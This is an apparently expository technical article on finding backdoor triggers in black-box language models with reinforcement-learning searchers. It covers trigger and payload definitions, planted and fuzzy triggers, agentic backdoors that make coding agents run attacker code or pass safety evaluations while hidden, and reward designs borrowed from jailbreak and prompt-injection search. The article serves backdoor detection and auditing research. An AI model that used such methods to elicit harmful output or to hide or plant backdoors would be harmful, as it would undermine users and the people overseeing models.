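# Finding the triggers of harmful behaviour in black-box language models with reinforcement learning

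## Triggers, backdoors and what an auditor can see through an interface

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a language model that someone chose in advance and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works normally. An auditor who cannot inspect the model's internals has to look for the trigger by sending inputs and reading replies. There are far too many possible inputs to try one by one, so some researchers use reinforcement learning to train a second model to search for the trigger. The second model proposes inputs, receives a score for the first model's reply to each one, and learns to propose inputs that score well.

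Gaperon, a family of open French-English language models, contains a harmless example. A Gaperon model normally continues an English text in English, but if a certain three-word Latin phrase follows the text, the model continues in French. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) report in *Gaperon* that the phrase works 91.2% of the time in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), 98.9% at 8 billion and 99.3% at 24 billion, although the trigger material made up only a few hundred-thousandths of one per cent of the training text. A second phrase switches the output to German. The team planted both phrases and published the models so that others could practise detection. A user who never typed either phrase would have no reason to suspect that the triggers exist.

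Someone who downloads a model from a public repository seldom gets that kind of notice. Hasan and Hossain (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that anyone can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), upload it and call it safe. The risk is also greater now that models run commands as well as write text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to execute an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a related attack in which an edit to fewer than ten neurons hides a short payload in a capable agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports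 that a change of date could set off that payload during a routine task, and that the edited agent behaves normally in standard safety evaluations. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built command-line agents with a similar flaw, and the largest ran the malicious command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present. These are laboratory demonstrations, and Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use its technique.

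### Two conditions

The payload is the behaviour that a trigger switches on, and a backdoor is a planted trigger together with its payload. In Gaperon, the trigger is the Latin phrase and the payload is the change of language. Trigger and payload are separate design choices, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists them as different components of an attack. An auditor who knows what the misbehaviour looks like may therefore still not know what triggers it.

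Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, give a definition precise enough to test. Take a set of prompts of some kind, for example requests that the model ought to refuse, and a yes-or-no test of whether a reply shows the behaviour in question. The model has a backdoor with a given trigger if two things hold on average over those prompts:

- with the trigger added, P(behaviour | prompt + trigger) ≥ α
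- without it, P(behaviour | prompt) ≤ λ

Here α is high and λ is low (1 ≥ α ≫ λ ≥ 0). The rate in the upper line is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which a candidate trigger produces the behaviour. The lower line excludes models that are unsafe with or without a trigger. A model that complies with every harmful request would score 100% with any phrase attached, even though the phrase had no effect.

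*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for a backdoor in speech models, in which the natural voice of one person, the target, sets off the payload, a false transcript. Whisper-medium produced the payload for 90.2% of the target's recordings and 1.7% of other speakers' recordings. For Parakeet, the figures were 97.0% and 0%. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B produced it for 77.4% of the target's recordings and 3.8% of other people's from the same collection, but on a separate benchmark of ordinary speech its false-positive rate averaged 26%, with a spread nearly as large across training runs. Whether λ is low for that model therefore depends on which recordings an auditor tries. For text models too, both rates are averages over a set of prompts that somebody chose, so an auditor who chooses a different set may get different rates.

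The yes-or-no test can also go wrong. When the payload is a single fixed sentence, a simple text match will find it. But Shen and colleagues concentrate on what they call functional backdoors, where the payload is a class of conduct, such as complying with forbidden requests or writing vulnerable code. Detecting this requires a judge, meaning a classifier or another language model that checks each reply for the conduct, and the judge's mistakes affect both rates.

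### Planted triggers and accidental ones

Shen and colleagues specify in the surrounding text that an attacker chose the trigger, but the two inequalities don't include this condition. This matters to an auditor because a string can satisfy both inequalities without anyone having planted it. Suppose an outsider experiments with an ordinary model and finds an odd string of words that gets it to comply with most harmful requests. The string meets both conditions as well as a planted trigger would, but it exploits a weakness that the developers never intended and probably did not know about. Microsoft, in a February 2026 account of its backdoor scanner, also allows that an improper change to a model, through "malicious activities or benign failures", could leave it with backdoor-like behaviour.

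A deliberately planted trigger may also fail to produce a working backdoor. The training text of Apertus, another open model family, included 50 conversations, each repeated twice, that were meant to make the model answer in German when a trigger appeared. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested the released models and found no reliable triggering in early tests. Either intent or effect can therefore be present without the other, and queries measure only the effect.

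### Strings, meanings and situations

The simplest trigger is an exact string, like Gaperon's Latin phrase. A semantic trigger depends on meaning or situation, so many different wordings can set it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses one in which the prompt must express an obsession with a fictional franchise. A plain question about the title of a Harry Potter book does not activate it because the tone is not obsessive. A trigger that depends on a circumstance, such as the date, who is speaking or which codebase a file belongs to, is better called a "situational trigger".

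Other authors classify triggers differently. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* divides them into fixed tokens and concepts, and counts both topics and dates as concepts. *Lethe* (2025) calls backdoors that respond to topic, style or sentence structure "triggerless". The label is confusing because these backdoors do have triggers, though not particular words or phrases. *Lethe* also has a separate category for backdoors that need several triggers at once. These are hard to find by search because supplying just one of the triggers doesn't change the model's behaviour.

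Even when a trigger is an exact string, altered or partial versions of it can still work. These are called fuzzy triggers. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, rearranged the three words of Gaperon's French trigger. Every order except full reversal worked at least 96% of the time, and full reversal still worked 69.8% of the time. The model reads the three words as nine tokens, or word fragments. When the researchers shuffled those tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts leaned towards French, compared with 98% with the trigger intact. Microsoft reports that other backdoored models also respond to fuzzy triggers, some of them to a single token of the original. Fuzzy triggers help a searcher because the target is a small region of inputs rather than a single point.

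Some triggers cannot be activated by any text prompt. The voice trigger of Krčo and colleagues leaves no trace in the transcript, so an auditor who can only type will never set it off. They also cite research in which the trigger is fine-tuning the model, which no prompt can imitate. An auditor can sometimes set off a date trigger, but if an agent reads the date from its surroundings, the auditor must be able to fake those surroundings.

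### Grades of access

What an auditor can find depends on what the interface lets through.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Black-box? |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send inputs and read the replies | Yes |
| Token probabilities | Also see how likely the model rated each possible next token | Yes |
| Control over the start of the reply | Write the reply's opening words and let the model continue | Yes |
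| Fine-tuning | Train the model further, then query the result | No |
| Full weights | Read and change the parameters, compute gradients, record internal activations | No |

Black-box access means access only through inputs and outputs, without weights, gradients or internal activations. In its strict form, the auditor sees only text. *BlackMirror* (2026), a detector for image generators, works under a similar restriction, where the defender sees the prompt and the resulting image but not the model's architecture, parameters or training data. Token probabilities and control over the start of the reply also count as black-box access because they pass through the interface, but they give an auditor much more than text does, and results that rely on them should be read with that in mind.

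Token probabilities can turn a yes-or-no signal into a graded one, because the payload may become more likely before the output text changes. How much this helps varies from backdoor to backdoor, and Gaperon is a discouraging case. Kulumba and colleagues compared the model's raw scores for French and English words, from which the probabilities are calculated. The median gap in favour of French was +5.5 with the trigger, −0.5 with the trigger's nine tokens scrambled, and −0.7 with no trigger tokens. A searcher who had every correct token in the wrong order would therefore see almost no sign of being close.

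An auditor who can write the first few words of a model's reply can often get harmful text out of it, because a reply that opens with agreement tends to continue in agreement. But if those opening words caused the harmful text, the auditor learns little about any trigger in the prompt.

Fine-tuning falls outside the definition because it changes the model under test, even when a provider offers it as a service without revealing the weights. Shen and colleagues' method needs fine-tuning access because it trains the suspect model to name its own trigger. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so it does not work through an interface. Pogorelec reports that reliably detecting backdoors made by editing a few neurons requires a comparison with the original weights, which a customer who pays per query cannot make.

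Researchers use "black-box" loosely in two respects. Sometimes the term describes the method rather than the auditor's access. For example, Hasan and Hossain test models that anyone can download, using a technique that needs only text queries. The term also leaves out what the auditor knows beforehand, which can matter as much as access. *BlackMirror* assumes a defender who knows the possible types of attack. Hasan and Hossain need some way to recognise malicious output. Shen and colleagues assume that the defender knows the payload but not the trigger, while Microsoft set out to assume knowledge of neither. An auditor who has text-only access but knows the payload can at least score outputs against it, whereas token probabilities are of little use to an auditor who does not know which tokens to watch.

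### Red-teaming and backdoor detection

Red-teamers look for any input that makes a model produce harm, while backdoor investigators want to know whether someone put a hidden trigger into the model, and what it is. Both can use the same queries and the same judge to read the replies. Once a red-teamer finds an input that works, they can report it and the developers can start on a fix. A backdoor investigator who finds the same input still has to work out whether it reveals a planted trigger or one of the many accidental weaknesses that ordinary models have.

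*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) notes that existing defences differ in what they detect as well as in the access they assume, and that several flag a suspicious input without assessing the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes detecting harmful behaviour as it occurs from finding its trigger. A monitor could block every occurrence of the payload without its operators ever learning what triggered it.

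Elicitation and recovery have different measures of success. Elicitation means finding any input that produces the behaviour of concern, and the attack success rate measures it directly. Recovery means finding the planted trigger or something recognisably equivalent. Any other input that produces the behaviour is a false trigger, which counts as elicitation but not as recovery.

Recovery is the harder of the two to score. In an experiment, the researchers know the true trigger, so they can compare the candidate with it. Shen and colleagues use the Jaccard score, which divides the number of elements the two triggers share by the number of distinct elements in both together. The score ignores order, so if the elements are tokens, a scrambled version of Gaperon's French trigger gets a perfect 1 even though it mostly fails to work. A trigger that works could also score 0. *Defense Against LLM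 Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes backdoored models in which substitute trigger words, distinct from the originals, also brought out harmful replies, and such a substitute could share no elements with the planted trigger.

Outside the laboratory, an auditor has no known trigger to compare a candidate with, and has to use controls to argue that the candidate is the real one. One control is to try the candidate on a comparable model believed to have no backdoor. If it works just as well there, it has probably exposed a weakness common to both models. Another control is a set of decoys. To isolate the effect of Gaperon's real triggers, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, made up ten fake Latin phrases for each language, with the same number of tokens in each word as the real triggers. An auditor who suspects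 a phrase can test similar decoys. If they switch the language too, the model is reacting to stray Latin in general rather than to that particular phrase.

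## How reinforcement learning searches for a trigger

An auditor needs a candidate trigger before they can run controls on it, and trying every possible string is practical only for very short ones. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, count V + V² + … + V^S possible triggers, where V is the vocabulary size and S is the maximum length considered, in tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion strings of two tokens, 33 trillion of three, and 3.5 × 10⁴⁰ of nine, the length of Gaperon's French trigger. A practical search therefore has to use the results of earlier queries to choose later ones.

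Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most automated attacks on language models as a loop of four steps, and an auditor can use the same loop to look for a trigger:

1. **Propose.** The searcher writes several candidate triggers.
2. **Score.** A program adds each candidate to some test prompts, sends them to the target model and passes the replies to the judge. The candidate's score is its attack success rate on those prompts.
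3. **Select.** The program works out which candidates did better than the others.
4. **Update.** The program adjusts the searcher so that it becomes more likely to write candidates like the better ones.

### Learning without the target's gradients

Developers normally train a neural network by computing a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to improve a score. Here the score depends on the target model, and an auditor with black-box access cannot compute how a small change to a candidate would alter the target's reply. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by computing gradients only for the searcher, which the auditor owns.

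The policy is the searcher's rule for choosing what to write. If the searcher is a language model, the policy is the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. An action is one choice of token, so a finished candidate is a sequence of actions. The reward is the numerical score the program gives the candidate.

Let πθ(c) be the probability that a searcher with parameters θ proposes candidate c, and let R(c) be the reward for c. The average reward is J(θ) = Σ πθ(c) R(c), summed over all candidates. Its gradient is

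∇θ J = Σ R(c) ∇θ πθ(c) = E[ R(c) ∇θ log πθ(c) ]

The second equality holds because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This equality turns a sum over every possible string into an average that the auditor can estimate from a few samples. R(c) enters only as a multiplier, so the auditor needs only its value from the target.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual working form of this estimate, the policy gradient:

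ĝ = Ê[ ∇θ log πθ(a_t | s_t) Â_t ]

- ĝ is the estimated gradient, and Ê is an average over a batch of samples.
- a_t is the action at step t, here the next token of the candidate.
- s_t is the state, here the searcher's instructions and the tokens it has written so far.
- πθ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the searcher chooses that token in that state.
- Â_t is the estimated advantage, meaning how much better the result was than expected.

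Using the advantage (the reward minus a typical score) instead of the raw reward reduces noise. If every candidate in a batch scored between 0.6 and 0.7, raw rewards would raise the probability of all of them by similar amounts. The advantage instead makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the average gradient, because probabilities always sum to one.

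### PPO and GRPO

One batch of samples gives only a rough estimate of the gradient, and a large step in a wrong direction can ruin the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced, limits the size of the step. It takes the ratio ρ_t between the new and old probabilities of an action and maximises the average of

min( ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t )

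With ε = 0.2, making a good action more likely brings no further gain once its probability is 20% above its old value. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit.

They also tried a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the new policy and the old one. It did somewhat worse than clipping, at 0.74 for the best setting. Researchers who train language models usually add a different KL penalty, which measures how far the model has moved from a frozen copy made before reinforcement learning began. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes the reward at each token as

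r_t = (score) − β log[ πθ(o_t | …) / π_start(o_t | …) ]

where o_t is the token, π_start is the frozen copy and β sets the strength of the penalty. (The original notation calls the frozen copy a reference model, but it has nothing to do with the clean control model that an auditor uses to check a candidate.) In a trigger search, the penalty keeps candidates close to the kind of text the searcher wrote before training. That helps if the trigger is a topic or a natural phrase. If it is an odd string of symbols, a strong penalty makes the right answer expensive to propose, so choosing β involves a guess about what kind of trigger is there.

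PPO normally needs a second network, often about as large as the first, to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. The searcher writes a group of G candidates in response to the same instructions, and the group's own average serves as the expected reward. Each candidate's advantage is

Â_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

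and every token in the candidate gets that same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training objective.

### A worked example

Suppose the searcher writes four candidates and the program tries each one on ten prompts that the target model would normally refuse.

| Candidate | Prompts on which it worked | Success rate | Difference from mean | Advantage |
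|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.69 |
| B | 0 of 10 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.69 |
| C | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.34 |
| D | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | +0.5 | +1.71 |

The mean is 0.2. The squared differences from the mean average 0.085, and the square root of that average is the standard deviation, about 0.29. The update makes D's tokens more likely and the tokens of the other three less likely. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to train a searcher on GPT-4.1's replies.

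C worked once, but the update still makes the searcher less likely to try it again. If C were a fragment of the planted trigger and D an accidental weakness, the search would now be moving towards a false trigger. The formula uses only success rates, so it can't distinguish a fragment of the trigger from an accidental weakness.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. If C is grouped with three candidates that fail completely, the mean falls to 0.025, the standard deviation falls to about 0.043, and C's advantage becomes +1.73. C's one success in ten prompts then counts as much as D's seven. This lets a search build on weak early signals, but it also amplifies chance successes. A worthless phrase that coincides with the payload 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten prompts. Testing each candidate on more prompts reduces the problem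 but requires more queries.

All the tokens in a candidate get the same advantage, so the update cannot single out the ones responsible for the reward. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as uniform credit. If only one word of D set off the payload, the update makes the other words more likely too, and the searcher has to try that word with different ones before it stops generating the useless words.

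Shen and colleagues ran a search much like this one, using GRPO and scoring each candidate on ten prompts per step. The reward stayed low and then rose sharply within a few training steps. However, they used the poisoned model itself as the searcher, and it might retain some information about its trigger that an outside searcher would lack.

### When every candidate fails

If all four candidates score 0, every difference from the mean is 0 and so is the standard deviation. This leaves the advantage undefined, so Bullwinkel and colleagues set it to 0. The group then changes the searcher only through the KL penalty, which pulls it back towards its starting point. This sparse-reward problem is serious for trigger searches because a well-made backdoor does nothing on almost every input.

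An auditor who sees a flat reward curve can't easily tell whether the search is about to succeed or never will. The guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run, on a task unrelated to triggers, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task. But according to the guide, a flat reward is also normal at the start of training. Nasr and colleagues found that their searcher performed poorly at first and then improved dramatically, most abruptly against one defence.

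Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, calculate how often a group is informative when each attempt either succeeds or fails. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, a group of K attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

If 1% of attempts succeed (s = 1%), about 4% of groups of four are informative, compared with about 72% of groups of 128. But if only one attempt in a million succeeds, even with groups of 128, about one group in 7,800 is informative.

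Partial credit can help more than larger groups. In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), a question-answering model trained in groups of four received no reward for its answers over several hundred steps when only an exact match counted. When the researchers gave credit for overlapping words, the average reward for answers was 0.23 by the fifth step. An auditor searching for a trigger can't measure overlap with the true trigger because they don't have it, so partial credit has to come from the target model's behaviour. Fuzzy triggers make this possible because a fragment that sometimes works will score above zero, but the scrambled tokens of Gaperon's French trigger would receive very little reward.

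Changes to the training algorithm don't supply the missing information either. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies for groups with identical rewards, including resampling until the scores differ and computing advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. Resampling works only if an attempt eventually succeeds. Advantages based on uncertainty still change the parameters, but without a successful attempt, nothing directs those changes towards the trigger.

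Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a small model that had to find paths through a graph. Methods that rewarded intermediate steps or encouraged varied answers all stayed at zero reward on the hard version of the task. Adding easier graphs to the training set solved the hard version without any change to the algorithm, but only some easier graphs helped. When they had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop, which was useless on graphs with ten.

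Yin and colleagues found a similar solution for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Their searcher never succeeded when they trained it directly against two recent models. They then trained it against a sequence of increasingly resistant models, checking before each stage that it already succeeded occasionally against the next model. Against the hardest model, the trained searcher succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 45.0% of test cases. When they left out the middle model of the sequence, the figure was 1.6%.

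This remedy suits elicitation much better than recovery. Different models share many accidental weaknesses, so practice on an easy model carries over to a hard one. But a planted trigger may exist in only one model, and practice on others cannot reveal which string its author chose. An auditor could plant triggers in other models and train the searcher on those, but the searcher would learn only what triggers tend to look like and would still have to find this one. Working through a sequence of ordinary models might even bias the searcher towards false triggers, because it would have practised finding shared weaknesses.

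### What the searcher can learn to write

The simplest thing to learn is one fixed string of tokens that works on many prompts. The auditor can read it, test it on a reference model and shorten it word by word, but it is still hard to find. *TrojLLM* (2023), which used reinforcement learning through a programming interface to construct a trigger and a poisoned prompt, warns that searching for both at once means exploring a very large space and may never settle on an answer. Its method first tunes a prompt to do its ordinary task well, then looks for a trigger, and finally modifies the prompt to make the trigger more effective.

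*Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (Karkevandi, Vishwamitra and Najafirad, 2024) describes an early token-level search that used only the target's text output. The target had no backdoor, and the search looked for strings that would stop it refusing requests. The researchers used soft Q-learning to train a small surrogate model to generate these strings. The surrogate estimates the future reward from each possible next token, then samples tokens, favouring those with higher estimates. Its reward increased with the measured similarity between the target's reply and a desired reply.

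Karkevandi and colleagues trained on 100 items and tested on 400 others. The success rate rose from 0.88 to 0.93 on the training items and from 0.87 to 0.91 on the test items, a gain of 16 successes out of 400. The small gap between the two sets suggests that the improved strings were not tailored to the training items. But the search began with strings that another method had found using full access to a different model, so it refined strings that already worked and did not have to find a first success. They also tested only one target model and counted successes by checking for stock refusal phrases, which can mistake an irrelevant reply for compliance. They described their results as preliminary.

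A searcher can instead learn to write a new prompt for each goal. *PIPETTE* (2026) explains that this makes exploration more efficient in prompt injection, because a single policy shares its exploration across many tasks, while a string-by-string method starts again each time. The trained policy can then produce thousands of successful inputs. This approach also suits semantic triggers, because the searcher can learn to write about a topic in many different words. However, the auditor gets a collection of prompts with no trigger marked, and still has to work out what the successful prompts have in common and whether that shared feature causes the harmful behaviour. The prompts may also be less varied than they look, since GRPO tends to reduce variety as training goes on.

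The most flexible search policy holds a conversation with the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained a policy to write single prompts, then trained it further to read each reply before writing its next message. Each turn earns its own reward, and the conversation ends early if a reply scores above 0.9. This policy could find a trigger that depends on how a conversation develops, which no single prompt would set off. But it also has more chances to talk an ordinary model into the behaviour, and when that happens over several turns, the auditor has to work out which message or combination of messages was responsible.

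### Learning compared with simpler searches

Random search draws candidates from a fixed source and doesn't use the results to choose new ones. Until its first informative group, a GRPO searcher does much the same thing but uses more compute. Its main advantage at that stage is that a language model's first guesses are better than random tokens. The model generates words, names, dates and phrases that a person might have chosen as a trigger, and rarely generates a random string of characters.

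Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidates, changes the promising ones and keeps the best results, using feedback without updating a model's parameters. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a language model read earlier attempts and their scores, then wrote new attempts. They warn that a yes-or-no score would have reduced this to random search, so they had a second model grade each attempt from 1 to 10 and included the target's replies as feedback. Their reinforcement-learning searcher also received feedback within each session, revising its candidate over five rounds. It ran 32 sessions for each sample, or 160 rounds with the target, so an auditor who pays for each query may prefer the evolutionary method.

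*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defences, compared its own automated search with two reinforcement learning searchers that use GRPO, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on a GPT-4o-mini agent. It first gave all three the same number of attempts, then let RL-Hammer and PISmith train on their full published schedules. PISmith's schedule was ten passes over 280 pairs of tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 45,000 attempts. The longer training improved both searchers against nearly every defence, PISmith substantially, but AutoDojo's search still did best against eight defences.

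For very short triggers, an auditor can try every token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this takes 32,000 queries, fewer than the 40,000 needed for 1,000 updates in the worked example, and it will rarely miss a one-token trigger that works reliably. *TokenScanner* (2026) scans the full vocabulary for backdoors in add-ons for image generators. It finds single-token triggers exactly and also finds fragments of longer ones, and most of these fragments can induce the backdoor behaviour too. Scanning all pairs of tokens would take a billion queries, so an auditor looking for longer triggers needs a way to narrow the list of tokens. Bhasin and colleagues compare the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a clean model and keep only the tokens that differ most, which requires access to both models' probabilities. Their next step also relies on the payload being a fixed phrase that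 the model produces with unusual confidence, and they say it would need significant changes for a backdoor that makes a model harmful in general.

A learned search should do better than these methods when the trigger is too long to enumerate, some early candidates succeed, and successful candidates are similar enough that finding one helps find others. It has a further advantage when the auditor can reuse the searcher across many goals or related models. If the trigger is an arbitrary string that works only when complete, a learned search is no better than guessing, because there is no pattern to learn until the string is found. If fragments of the trigger also work, the auditor can scan single tokens first and start the searcher from any that had an effect, so that its first groups already contain some successes.

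## What the search is rewarded for

PPO and GRPO learn about the target model only through the reward, so the reward formula largely determines what the search finds. The worked example used the success rate alone, which favoured an accidental weakness over a possible fragment of the trigger. Other rewards give the searcher something to learn from when nearly every candidate fails, or discourage inputs that would produce harm in any model. Researchers often combine several terms in a sum, as Shen and colleagues did in their search for planted triggers.

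In the formulas below, c is a candidate trigger, p is a test prompt, x is the full input with the candidate in it, y is the target's reply, and S(x, y) is the judge's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

### Scoring the reply

The most direct reward is a judge's harm score, averaged over the replies the target might give:

R(c) = E[ S(x, y) ]

This needs only text access. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, use such a score to train a searcher that tries to get prohibited technical instructions out of open models. Their rubric gives no credit to replies that merely avoid refusing or discuss the topic in general terms, and only a perfect score counts as a success in the final evaluation. This strictness gives the searcher little to learn from. They picked tasks on which thousands of earlier attempts had all failed, and a searcher trained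 directly on the score succeeded at all on only one of twelve combinations of task and target. A more lenient rubric would give more signal, but some of it would come from replies that nobody would call harmful.

An auditor who knows what the payload looks like can compare the reply with a known output y* instead:

R(c) = sim(y, y*)

Here sim measures the similarity between two texts. Karkevandi and colleagues used a reward of this type, and it too needs only text access. It gives partial credit, but a refusal that repeats the request can score higher than a harmful reply in different words if the refusal shares more words with the desired answer. The simplest version is a yes-or-no text match, which avoids that problem but gives no partial credit. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, look for prompts that produce an exact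 string, which suits a backdoor with a fixed payload, and for prompts that produce any reply fitting a written rubric, which suits a functional backdoor.

If the interface reveals token probabilities, the auditor can also measure how close the target came to giving the known answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Atoxia*, start from a harmful answer and train a searcher to write a question together with the opening words of a reply, y_pre, that make the answer likely. The reward is

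R = log P(y* | x, y_pre)

where P is the target's probability of continuing with y*. The program gets this number by adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it doesn't have to wait for the target to produce the answer.

Suppose prompt A gives the payload a probability of one in a million and prompt B gives it one in ten thousand. An auditor who only read replies would probably not see the payload in a hundred attempts with either prompt. The log-probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so the searcher can learn straight away that B is better.

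Du and colleagues trained searchers against small open models and tested them on held-out items from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions with matching answers. Judged by keyword matching, a single attempt succeeded on 82.7% of items for Vicuna-7B, 73.1% for Mistral-7B and 18.3% for Llama-2-7B. The searcher trained on Llama-2 also succeeded on 41.4% of items against GPT-4o, which was not used in its training. Such transfer is useful for elicitation, but it suggests a false trigger to an auditor looking for a backdoor.

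The opening words, y_pre, can also earn part of the reward by themselves, so an auditor who wants to find a trigger should leave them out and let the searcher control only the prompt. The reward is tied to one wording of the answer, so a prompt that makes the payload likely in other words could score badly. A candidate can also be close to the real trigger without making the payload noticeably more likely, as with Gaperon's French trigger.

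### Many prompts, few words

A searcher that writes whole prompts can earn a high score with an input that works once, for one request. A trigger should work on many, so an auditor can hold the candidate fixed and average over n test prompts:

R(c) = (1/n) Σ S(p_i + c, y_i)

This reward is the attack success rate if the judge only answers yes or no, and it also needs only text access. It requires n queries per candidate. If n is small, some candidates will score well by chance, so the auditor should retest the best ones on new prompts before trusting their scores.

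Averaging the score over a broad set of prompts also favours broad weaknesses over narrow backdoors. If a backdoor works only on requests for code, and a tenth of the test prompts are requests for code, the true trigger can score no more than about 0.1. An accidental weakness that works half the time on every kind of prompt would score 0.5. An auditor who suspects a narrow backdoor should therefore also run the search on each kind of prompt separately.

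In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to meaning by searching for categories of user queries, described in ordinary language, that make a model violate the character its developers specified. A category succeeds if its queries reliably cause violations, however they are worded. The researchers contrast this with prompt optimisation, which tends to find strings that real users are unlikely to type. When the trigger is semantic, a category is also closer to what an auditor wants to know than a list of successful prompts.

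Averaging doesn't remove useless words from a candidate. A brevity term does, by charging for each token:

R(c) = (success rate) − λ × (number of tokens in c)

The auditor can count the tokens without any access to the target, but has to choose λ. Suppose a nine-token trigger works 99% of the time and a three-token fragment of it works 85% of the time. At λ = 0.01, the full trigger scores 0.90 and the fragment 0.82. At λ = 0.03, the fragment scores higher, 0.76 to 0.72. A strong brevity term therefore pushes the search from planted triggers towards fuzzy ones. That may be acceptable if the auditor only needs proof that a backdoor exists, but it makes the exact trigger harder to recover. A strong brevity term would also work badly for a trigger that needs a long passage of text, such as a writing style. The auditor can avoid choosing λ by leaving brevity out of the training and then deleting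 words one at a time from whatever the search finds.

### Penalising harmful prompts

A model may give an abusive reply simply because the prompt was abusive. Yu and Sagae (2021) met this problem in *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models*, where they trained a generator to produce what they called triggers, user messages that led the chatbot BlenderBot to reply offensively. Nobody had planted these triggers in BlenderBot.

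BlenderBot wrote both the user messages and the replies. To steer the user messages, the researchers inserted a set of adjustable internal values, called trigger hidden states, ahead of the conversation. They removed these values before the model replied. A safety classifier scored each reply, and PPO used the score as a reward to adjust the inserted values while the rest of the model stayed frozen. The reward came from output text, but generating the messages required access to the model's internals, so the method as a whole is not black-box.

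Trained on the classifier's score alone, the generator learned to write offensive messages. Yu and Sagae therefore applied the same classifier to the message and subtracted the result:

R(x) = r(y) − KL(x) − w · r(x)

Here r is the classifier's raw score for "unsafe", KL(x) is a penalty for departing from the model's ordinary writing, and w is the weight of the new term. Human raters then judged about 150 examples from each version.

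| Version | Unsafe replies | Unsafe prompts | Quality of prompts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.21% | 16.45% | 3.98 |
| PPO | 22.37% | 23.68% | 3.53 |
| PPO with prompt penalty | 26.32% | 17.11% | 3.88 |

The penalty brought the rate of unsafe prompts almost back to its original level and restored most of the lost quality. The evidence that it also produced more unsafe replies is weaker. The rise from 22.37% to 26.32% amounts to about six replies, and the classifier gave the penalised version's replies a slightly lower average probability of being unsafe, 30.57% against 32.63%.

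With the penalty, at least 9% of the exchanges paired a safe prompt with an unsafe reply, because 26.32% of the replies were unsafe but only 17.11% of the prompts were. The other two versions had more unsafe prompts than unsafe replies, so the totals alone can't rule out that unsafe prompts provoked every unsafe reply.

The subtraction works because it removes credit for harm that the prompt supplied. Suppose an insulting message scores 0.8 for harm and draws a reply that scores 0.9, while a polite message scores 0.1 and draws a reply that scores 0.7. Without the penalty, the insulting message earns the higher reward. With a penalty weight of w = 0.5, the insulting message earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.50 and the polite one earns 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. The search therefore moves towards failures that a reader of the prompt would not have predicted. These include backdoors with innocuous triggers, but also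 many accidental failures, such as BlenderBot's.

For backdoors that make a model comply with forbidden requests, the auditor has to apply the penalty only to the candidate trigger, because the test prompts are harmful by design and penalising them would only add a constant to every score. Even then, the penalty would steer the search away from a planted trigger that contained an offensive word.

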